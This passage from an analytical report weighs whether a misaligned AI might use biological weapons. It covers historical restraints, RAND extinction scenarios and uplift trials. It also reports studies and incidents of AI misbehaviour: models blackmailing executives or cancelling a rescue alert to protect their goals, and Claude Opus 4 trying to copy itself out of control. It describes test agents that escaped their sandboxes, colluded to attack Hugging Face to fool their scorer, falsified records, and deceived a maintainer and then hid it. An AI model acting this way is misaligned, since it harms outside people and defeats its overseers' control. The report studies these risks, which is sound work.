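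Bengio answers that attackers fear falling ill themselves, and some of the history fits this. When Nixon warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics, he was partly warning about the danger to Americans, and the Soviet programme's accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios that he worries more about an accidental release from a deliberate programme than about a government deciding to attack.

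Fear of infection does not work as the main explanation, though. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so an army could use it far from its own troops with little risk of starting an epidemic at home. If infection were the main worry, anthrax should have been common in war, but it has rarely been used, and the German agents who used it in the First World War were attacking horses and mules. A smallpox accident near the Aral Sea did not stop the Soviet Union from founding Biopreparat two years later. Japan, the one country that attacked with biological weapons on a large scale, used plague, which can spread between people.

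Bengio's explanation works much better for highly contagious pathogens, which no country could expect to keep outside its borders. Restraint matters most for these pathogens because they could threaten whole populations. But an AI cannot catch them, so the risk of the disease spreading back would not deter it unless it still needed human workers.

Another reason armies dislike disease as a weapon is that they cannot control it. A commander wants to know what a weapon will do, where and by when, but an infection may take days to show and then spread to the wrong people. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) describes these weapons as unpredictable and indiscriminate. An AI that wanted everyone dead might not care, but one that wanted to make a limited threat, or to spare its workers or human allies, would have the same problem as the commander.

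### Retaliation without a country to strike

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim can identify the attacker and hurt them. Both are difficult with disease. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, point out that an attacker can hide its preparations inside legitimate science and that the effects may be delayed or ambiguous. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) concludes that the United States has no overall strategy for deterring biological attacks, and the attackers it covers are human.

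An AI has no cities or population to threaten. The main action people could take against it is to shut it down, which would require knowing which system was responsible and where its copies were running. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told Wiblin that better methods for working out whether somebody engineered a pathogen, and possibly who, would deter attacks. With an AI, investigators would also have to establish whether a person or a machine had directed the work.

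If an engineered disease appeared and people suspected an AI, governments might switch off every large data centre they could reach without waiting for proof. An AI that expected this and could not run anywhere else would have a reason not to attack, even if it was sure nobody could trace the attack. Such an indiscriminate shutdown would itself be very damaging.

### Taboo and law

Few weapons are as widely condemned as biological weapons. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that 190 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It describes the norm against these weapons as strong but the institutions behind it as weak. Talks on strengthening the treaty were still deadlocked at the end of 2025.

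The Soviet case shows that signing a treaty may not restrain a state when there are no inspectors. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using its biological weapons in a war, so the moral taboo may have restrained use more than possession. But the Soviet Union also faced an enemy with nuclear weapons, which would also explain why it held back.

No treaty binds an AI. Training might give one something like a moral aversion to biological weapons, but a misaligned AI's training has by definition gone wrong somewhere, so it would be rash to assume that it has this aversion. The taboo against these weapons could still hinder an AI that needed human help, because a technician or supplier who realised what it was doing might refuse to help or might call the police.

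Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, yet outsiders learned its full nature only after the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials did have suspicions, and the US State Department dates the first US report to Congress on Soviet violations to January 1984, about eleven years after the programme's Biopreparat network began. An AI working against humanity would probably find such secrecy harder to maintain. The Soviet workers were employed by their own government, which could punish them for talking and tell them they were defending their country. An AI could hardly make that appeal. It would have to deceive or threaten its helpers, and either would be difficult to keep up with a large workforce.

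### Skill, and easier ways to do harm

Aum tried to use anthrax and failed, so lack of skill is the best explanation in its case. *my best 11,600-word guess* argues that each of the cult's mistakes came from a gap in its knowledge, and that it would have had a reasonable chance of success if it had drawn on experts outside its closed leadership. This is possible, but nobody can rerun the attack to check, and a group that corrects one mistake may go on to make another.

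Biosecurity experts have long said that the need for hands-on laboratory skill keeps these weapons out of most people's reach. In his notes, Wiblin accepts that they have been right so far but argues that AI is now weakening this barrier. A very capable AI would probably have the knowledge that Aum lacked. It might still share the cult's other difficulty, which was getting help from outsiders while working in secret. The size of the Soviet workforce also shows that a large programme needs a lot of labour as well as expertise.

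After anthrax failed, Aum chose a weapon it could make work. Most violent people never consider biology, because guns and bombs are easier to get and to understand. This preference for easier methods could restrain an AI more than it restrains people, because an AI would have the quieter routes to power that Shulman describes, which a cult lacks. An AI that could buy a data centre, for example, would have little reason to start a plague to gain control of it.

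Still, the preference for simple means depends on the attacker's goal. Sarin was a reasonable substitute for anthrax when the target was a few trains full of people, but it could not replace a contagious disease if the aim were to kill most of humanity. An AI that wanted power would have far more easy alternatives to biological weapons, such as buying data centres, than one that specifically needed people dead.

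### Too few cases to separate the causes

The restraints usually came together. In 1969 the United States had reason to fear an epidemic, doubted that it could control the weapons and had nuclear weapons to rely on instead. Any one of these might have been enough for Nixon to give up the programme, or it might have taken all three. Researchers have only a few dozen programmes and attacks to study, too few to compare attackers who had one restraint with attackers who had another. They mostly have to rely on what decision-makers said at the time, which is weaker evidence because decision-makers have reasons to sound principled.

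The known cases are also a skewed sample. Outsiders learned much of what they know about Biopreparat because the Soviet Union, which ran it, collapsed. Programmes that stayed secret are missing from the history, and so are any attacks that doctors mistook for natural outbreaks. These gaps would tend to make biological weapons look less widely pursued or used than they were.

Every actor in these cases was also human, with a body and a need for food, money and other people. An AI that did not fear infection, punishment or disgrace would lack several restraints at once, and no government or group in the historical record was in that position. Aum comes closest, because it wanted a catastrophe and neither law nor the threat of retaliation stopped it from trying. It failed because it lacked skill, and one failed cult is weak evidence of what a more competent attacker with the same aim would do.

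## How AI systems behave in tests and in real incidents

Researchers can put an AI system through the same staged crisis a thousand times and count what it does, but they can't rerun a historical case such as Aum's anthrax attack. In these staged tests, models have had to choose whether to launch nuclear weapons, blackmail an executive or leave someone to die. In July 2026, AI systems attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, so some evidence now comes from real incidents. Most of the evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account.

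### Simulated catastrophes

One early test resembles Bengio's example of an AI that kills people to fix the climate. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, gave GPT-4 a function that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He then told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and pointed out that humans are their biggest cause. Ng reports in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* that he tried many versions of the prompt and GPT-4 never called the function. It chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng considers the chance that a misaligned AI would wipe people out by accident "vanishingly small". An informal test of one model is weak evidence for that claim, especially since the publicity campaign let GPT-4 look helpful without hurting anyone.

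*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a harder choice in a far larger experiment, with 14,400 simulations across 12 language models. Its four scenarios set an agent's helpfulness against its harmlessness and honesty, so that doing the job well could mean doing something catastrophic. Some agents took catastrophic actions without being urged to, and some also used deception. Agents disobeyed instructions and a superior's orders. Stronger reasoning often increased these risks.

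The study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it provides no direct evidence about pathogens because the forbidden act in its laboratory scenario was editing human genes. All 12 models it tested are now old. Its finding about reasoning is a reason to worry about newer models, but it can't replace testing them.

Researchers have tested newer models mostly in war games, and the results conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models played national leaders. They seldom chose violent or nuclear action, but occasionally did so even when the game began without a conflict. Almost every one of Kenneth Payne's more recent games involved battlefield nuclear weapons, and in 21 games no model took any of the eight options for backing down, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated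 war scenarios* (2026). But the eight frontier models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which uses scenarios written by experts, nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons.

These findings may conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model picks a nuclear strike on 5% of its turns. In a 40-turn game, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The model would look restrained if researchers counted single decisions, but reckless if they counted games with a strike. Payne told Axios that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely", so the difference in counting is unlikely to explain the whole conflict. The models' answers in the benchmark also often changed from one run to the next, and the most aggressive models were among the least consistent.

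The benchmark's models threatened to use nuclear weapons far more often than they used them. Shulman argued that an AI might similarly want a pathogen as a threat it never carried out. But the models were playing governments, which do make nuclear threats, and their choices depended more on which country they were playing than on sentences urging a nuclear strike. They were probably predicting what a particular government would do, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an AI would do for its own ends.

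### Harming someone to protect a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested something closer to an AI acting for its own ends. The researchers gave models a goal, such as serving American interests, then placed them in a fictional company where that goal was under threat. Some models blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them.

In the most extreme version of the test, an automatic alert was about to send help to a person whose life was in danger. The AI could cancel the alert with an override code, and letting the person die would protect the AI's goal. Anthropic reported that some models canceled the alert in this deliberately artificial situation.

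*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reuses this scenario and prints the instructions for the automated judge that reads each transcript. The judge should count a run as harmful only if the AI understood that the code would prevent the rescue. If the AI thought the code confirmed the emergency call and used it to try to save the person, it made a fatal mistake but did not choose to kill. Any figure for how often models "murder" someone therefore depends on a judgement about what the model understood.

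Anthropic found related behaviour when it assessed its own model, Claude Opus 4. According to the summary of the company's report in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the model sometimes tried to copy itself out of the company's control or to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down, when extreme situations primed it to think strategically. This is a small-scale example of what the instrumental argument describes, since staying in operation helped the model keep its goal.

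*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) examines what drives a model's choice when it must either do harm or lose its goal. Jaipersaud and Creager presented many such conflicts to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with stakes ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. In some tests the model had to answer with a single letter, in others it read a story and replied freely, and in others it had to discover the conflict by searching a simulated mailbox.

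They asked the model to compare goals and harms in pairs to measure how important it rated each goal and how severe it rated each harm. They then used a weighted sum of the two ratings to predict what the model would do when a goal and a harm came into conflict. The sum explained more than half of the variation in what the model did in conflicts held back for testing. The model was more likely to choose harm over refusal when it rated the goal as more important, and less likely when it rated the harm as more severe.

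That is mildly reassuring about mass killing, since killing millions of people is about as severe as a harm can be. But a model that adds up the two has no absolute prohibitions. If the pattern held far beyond the cases in the study, a sufficiently important goal could outweigh any number of deaths. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds that far, or that other models follow it.

Jaipersaud and Creager also split the usual headline figure into two parts:

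harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Suppose that in 100 runs a model does harm in 10, refuses in 5 and does not reach a decision in the other 85. It does harm in two-thirds of the 15 runs where it reaches a decision. The harmful-action rate across all 100 runs is 10%, which could be misread as meaning that the model refuses in the other 90%.

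These numbers are only an illustration, but the researchers found the same problem in their agent simulations. The harmful-action rate there was low mostly because the model never reached a decision, and to a lesser extent because it refused. A more capable agent might reach a decision every time, but it would not necessarily do more harm, because it might also find a safe alternative. This way of counting puts finding a safe alternative in the same category as getting lost.

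### Hostility that nobody asked for

In these experiments the model started with an acceptable goal and did harm to protect it. Work on emergent misalignment shows that ordinary-looking training can also make a model openly hostile. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the test on four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series. The researchers trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They then asked eight open-ended questions, thirty times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers. Alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four families. The copies trained on secure code serve as a check that learning to write code does not cause the drop by itself.

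*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after several other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The researchers also found patterns of activity inside the models that resemble characters. One, which they call a toxic persona, had the strongest control over the hostile answers. On this account, training on the flawed code teaches the model to play a bad character, and it keeps playing that character when the subject changes.

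The instrumental argument assumes an AI that sees people as an obstacle, but an AI with a hostile persona could want to hurt them without that reason. Greenblatt attributed a small share of the expected deaths in a takeover to AIs that actively want to harm people. Emergent misalignment is one way a developer could create such an AI by accident.

A malicious answer is still far from a plan to kill people. Wang and colleagues describe the answers as stereotypically malicious, like a film villain's. Researchers mostly measure them one question at a time, and a model could give such answers without consistently pursuing any goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect spreads widely but unevenly across questions. Wang and colleagues reversed it with a few hundred harmless training examples. That remedy works only if the developer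 notices the problem, which is easier when a model is openly malicious than when it hides its aims.

### Does a staged choice count?

These experiments are a poor guide to how often AIs will blackmail people, because the scenarios are contrived. A real employee who learned of a threat to their project would have dozens of options, but the test leaves the AI with two and makes one of them terrible. Many people dismiss the experiments for this reason. But the contrived scenarios give much less reason to think that AIs would never blackmail anyone, since even a rare situation may arise when millions of people use the same model.

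In Jaipersaud and Creager's tests, adding a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, while letting it act through a tool rather than reply in text made it more likely to do harm. Making it discover the facts for itself lowered the rate of harm again. The conflicts that looked most dangerous in a few lines of text still tended to look most dangerous with the story added. These results suggest that a contrived test is a poor guide to how often harm will happen but a fairly good guide to which situations are riskiest.

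Another complaint is that the model is only playing a part. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about a threatened AI that turns on its makers, and a test that resembles one may lead the model to continue the story. That may well be what happens in some of these tests. But a role-playing agent with access to a real email account still sends real emails. In one of Jaipersaud and Creager's set-ups, the letter the model chose almost perfectly predicted the action it then took. Role-play matters more for predicting what the model will do afterwards, because it may drop the character when the story changes, and a plan to prepare a pathogen in secret would have to survive months of unrelated work.

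The hardest problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Test results could understate the risk, because a model that was hiding its aims would behave well whenever it suspected that people were watching. They could also overstate it, because a model that took the scenario for fiction might do things it would refuse to do in a real situation.

It is difficult to keep an agent from finding out who is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a trial in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026). Its staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human involved.

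### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest evidence that AIs break rules outside fiction comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, but those in contact with one another mostly acted together. Of 533 agents that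 had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious.

ExploitGym included some impossible tasks by mistake, and agents that received them began looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that within four hours they had a method that worked on every task. They did not rely on it because they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had reached the answer, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents went on to attack a company, largely to learn about the scorer.

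Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning, conclude that learning how to fool the scorer seems to have mattered more to the agents than finding answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. Early reports such as Fortune (2026) had described the agents as looking for answers.

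The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to give up their chance of passing so that the group could learn something. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the examples investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

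According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model running with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible for the incident. The company accepts that its models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company traced the behaviour to May and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

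The investigation was independent, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove anything that was not already public. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their account of the motives of the agents they investigated is based on those agents' written reasoning, which may leave things out. That reasoning is still much better evidence about motive than anyone has for Biopreparat or Aum, since nobody could read the thoughts of the people who ran them.

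### The British tests of late July

AISI had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

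| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things an earlier one had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, so the results do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about a fifth of the time.

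In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, although it says several cases came close to causing it.

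These agents deceived people, which the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to attempt. Nobody had told them to do so, and AISI thinks the deception came from persistently trying to finish the task. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because others behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

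AISI does not know how far the agents understood that their targets were real. An agent that thought the whole internet was part of the exercise would be less culpable but hardly safer, since the messages reached real people regardless. People usually worry that evaluation awareness will lead a model to behave well in tests and badly in the real world, but here an agent may have mistaken the real world for a test. A future AI that made the same mistake about a laboratory could release a real pathogen.

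Both incidents happened during hacking tests, and neither involved biology. The agents had the skills and tools to attack software. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

### Broken limits and narrow aims

People who fear an AI takeover have good reason to find this behaviour alarming. According to the instrumental argument, an AI with an ordinary task will seek access and resources it wasn't given, and these agents did so knowing they were breaking the rules. Hundreds of them also organised themselves without permission, which is relevant to whether one AI would report another. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing, which is especially hard to explain if each was simply trying to get a good score.

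However, everything the agents did was aimed at completing the test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never meant (Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). No agent in these accounts tried to gain lasting power or hurt people for its own sake. The attack on Hugging Face faded when many of the runs ended on 12 July.

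The second reading fits the evidence about aims better, but an AI with a narrow aim can still be dangerous. Bengio's climate AI has a narrow aim, and it kills people because they are in the way of its task. In July the obstacles were a scorer and a maintainer who would not accept some code, and the agents responded by hacking and lying. Nobody knows whether they would have injured someone if that had been the only way to complete their task. Jaipersaud and Creager's results suggest that they would have been more likely to refuse if the harm had been more severe, but those results come from a single, much weaker model.

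The agents' goals were also short-lived. An agent whose task ends within days gains nothing from building up power for later and has no time to prepare a biological weapon. A system that pursued one goal for years would have time to do both. It would also have more reason to protect itself and to keep its human workers alive until it could replace them. It might be more careful than the July agents, since it would have more to lose if caught. Experiments that last a few hours cannot show which of these effects would be stronger.

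The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and study their training data, which would let them test this directly. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

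## Studies of whether an AI could carry out a biological attack

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, an American think tank, examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone and what means it would need. It does not consider whether an AI would try.

Nearly all the other research measures how much a language model helps a person do biology. Those measurements are far more precise than RAND's scenarios, but they don't show whether an AI could carry out an attack itself, because an AI has no hands to do the physical work.

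### What extinction would take

Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it with three scenarios: nuclear war, disease and deliberate overheating of the planet.

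The nuclear scenario fell well short of extinction, because the team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Overheating was the most serious challenge to the hypothesis, because some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, although the team could not say how an AI would play a key part in releasing them. Disease fell between the two. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as concluding that the team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer calls it a plausible threat that would be immensely challenging to carry out.

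His arithmetic shows why. If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people, one person in 10,000 would survive:

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population, so even this disease would leave more than a hundred times as many survivors as needed.

The calculation also assumes that everybody catches the disease. If 1% of people avoid it because they live somewhere remote or isolate themselves in time, about 80 million more people survive, a hundred times the 800,000 who survive infection. Vermeer's team also thought the main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they realised what was happening. In *AI 2027*, the fictional AI needs drones to kill the remaining survivors.

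Counting survivors can make extinction look harder than it is, though. If 800,000 people survived worldwide, a city of a million would have about a hundred people left, with no working power supply and no food deliveries. The RAND researchers accept that a population this small would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. They also point out that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill everyone.

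The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people. Vermeer still thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The need for an objective does not necessarily contradict Soares's argument about an indifferent AI, because he has in mind one whose industry covers the planet, a case RAND did not study. The requirement is convincing for disease. An epidemic might start by accident, but finding the last survivors would take deliberate effort.

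RAND did not study smaller disasters, but its reasoning implies that they would take much less to cause. Saeri and colleagues used a million deaths, or one person in 8,000 worldwide, to illustrate the top level of their scale.

| Requirement | Why extinction by disease needs it | What a million deaths would need |
|---|---|---|
| An objective of extinction | The attacker has to keep going after most people are dead | Any goal that an epidemic would serve |
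| Control of physical systems | The AI has to start the pandemic and then reach isolated survivors | Enough control to start one outbreak |
| The ability to persuade people and hide | Preparations on that scale would take many helpers and a long time | Probably fewer helpers and less time in hiding |
| The ability to continue without people | The workers who maintain the AI die or stop coming to work | Nothing, if most of those workers are still alive |

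RAND studied the risk of extinction, so its findings do not rule out a catastrophic threat from AI-made pathogens. An attack that falls short of extinction could still be difficult, as Aum's failure with anthrax shows.

### No deadline after a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory disputed RAND's conclusion in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that RAND imagined an AI trying to kill everyone directly, whereas people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control by showing its strength, and then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment under the post adds that the AI would have billions of years to do so.

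If people had permanently lost control to an AI, most of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink. An isolated village that outlasted an epidemic would still face an AI in permanent control. The AI could also take the time to build robots and stop depending on human workers.

But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how easily an AI could force a surrender. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and they were free again five years later. Deaths alone do not produce a surrender. COVID-19 has officially killed about seven million people, and no government handed over power as a result, even though the share of humanity killed was roughly seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam. An AI would have to make a credible threat and offer people something in return for obeying. Shulman's plan for biological deterrence ran into the same difficulties.

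Another commenter fairly objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because RAND did not estimate how likely an AI takeover is, and the Observatory did not show that a pathogen could kill everyone without a takeover. The Observatory's reply does make RAND's work less reassuring about extinction in general. It adds little to the case for worrying about pathogens in particular, since an AI that already ruled the world would have little need for one.

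The Observatory also questioned RAND's view that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to do physical work. It replied that an AI could steal money and hire people. RAND had allowed for human help, so the two disagree about how easily an AI could get it.

### What novices achieve with a chatbot

Researchers have much better data on whether AI helps people plan a biological attack than on whether an AI could carry one out itself. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested in 2024 whether a version of Claude helped people with basic laboratory procedures and found no evidence that it did. In a later exercise, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its normal safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious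 mistakes than those who had only the internet.

The trial was small, with eight to ten people in each group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Of the seven AI developers the institute reviewed, only Anthropic had run a trial of this kind by then. Carrying out a plan also takes practical skill, materials and persistence, so being able to write one doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

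*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of practical skill, a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. About half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the others had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a set of tasks that together served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus.

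Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made people less likely to succeed.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have reduced the chance of success. They put the probability that AI helped at all at roughly 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

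The trial was too small to show that chatbots do not help, although people often cite it as proof of that. It is better evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got before they gave up or ran out of time. Those with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

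The results were poor partly because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They focused on a task in which only 12 people in the AI group succeeded. According to the original count, 56 people had made the right choices at the computer before starting the practical work, so nearly all the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill.

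When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate among people who reached the practical work with a sound plan was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). The 41% may overstate the group's skill, because people who planned well might also have been more careful in the lab, and nobody knows how the others would have done with a better plan. Still, the higher rate makes lack of skill look like a smaller barrier than it did at first.

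Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit. Nobody has run one yet, so the best laboratory evidence about novices comes from models more than a year old.

### Experts and the developers' thresholds

AI companies now worry as much about their models helping experts as about them helping beginners. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 and CB-2. According to its September 2026 account of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

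Anthropic reached the same verdict on several models in 2026, though its confidence changed. It treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant help. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but by Mythos 5.1 it said that the model has CB-1 capabilities, rather than that it "treats" the model as having them.

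These judgements rest largely on trials with experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model, covers expert assessments and two uplift trials. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, the experts' median rating of the model's help was 2 out of 4, and none of them gave it the top mark. In a trial on virology protocols, the average was 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. If a critical failure is one that would make the work fail, the typical result was closer to success but would still have failed.

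Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did better. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of two exercises in which teams of experts had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task. In the exercise on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. In the exercise on rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said the same.

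Graders estimated that reproducing the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, about seven times as long as the teams took with Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and running calculations, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

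Without an expert to catch those mistakes, an AI would have to catch them itself. *CB Threat Models*, which also summarises the Mythos Preview results, lists similar weaknesses, including a tendency to over-engineer and trouble telling a workable approach from an unworkable one. These weaknesses may limit an AI acting alone more than any gap in its knowledge, so even a model that makes experts seven times faster could be of little use without them.

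It is hard for outsiders to check where Anthropic sets the threshold for CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached it, but he complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by intuition, without saying what result would have changed its decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the judgement depends mostly on evaluations run with people. These are more realistic than automated quizzes, but they are slow and involve few participants, while new models come out every couple of months. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, and it has a commercial reason to find them safe enough to sell and perhaps some reason to make them sound impressive.

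People outside the company also think the most dangerous capabilities are still to come. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in August 2026 that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's reporting. He thinks this could change as models built specially for biology improve. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists have already used such models to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

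None of this contradicts the novice trial. Anthropic's CB-1 judgement concerns what newer models could do for somebody with some technical background. The people in the trial were mostly undergraduates, many from outside biology, and they used 2025 models. But the trial is a reason to be careful with any threshold based on written work, because success on paper has so far been a poor predictor of success in the laboratory.

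### Is laboratory skill still a barrier?

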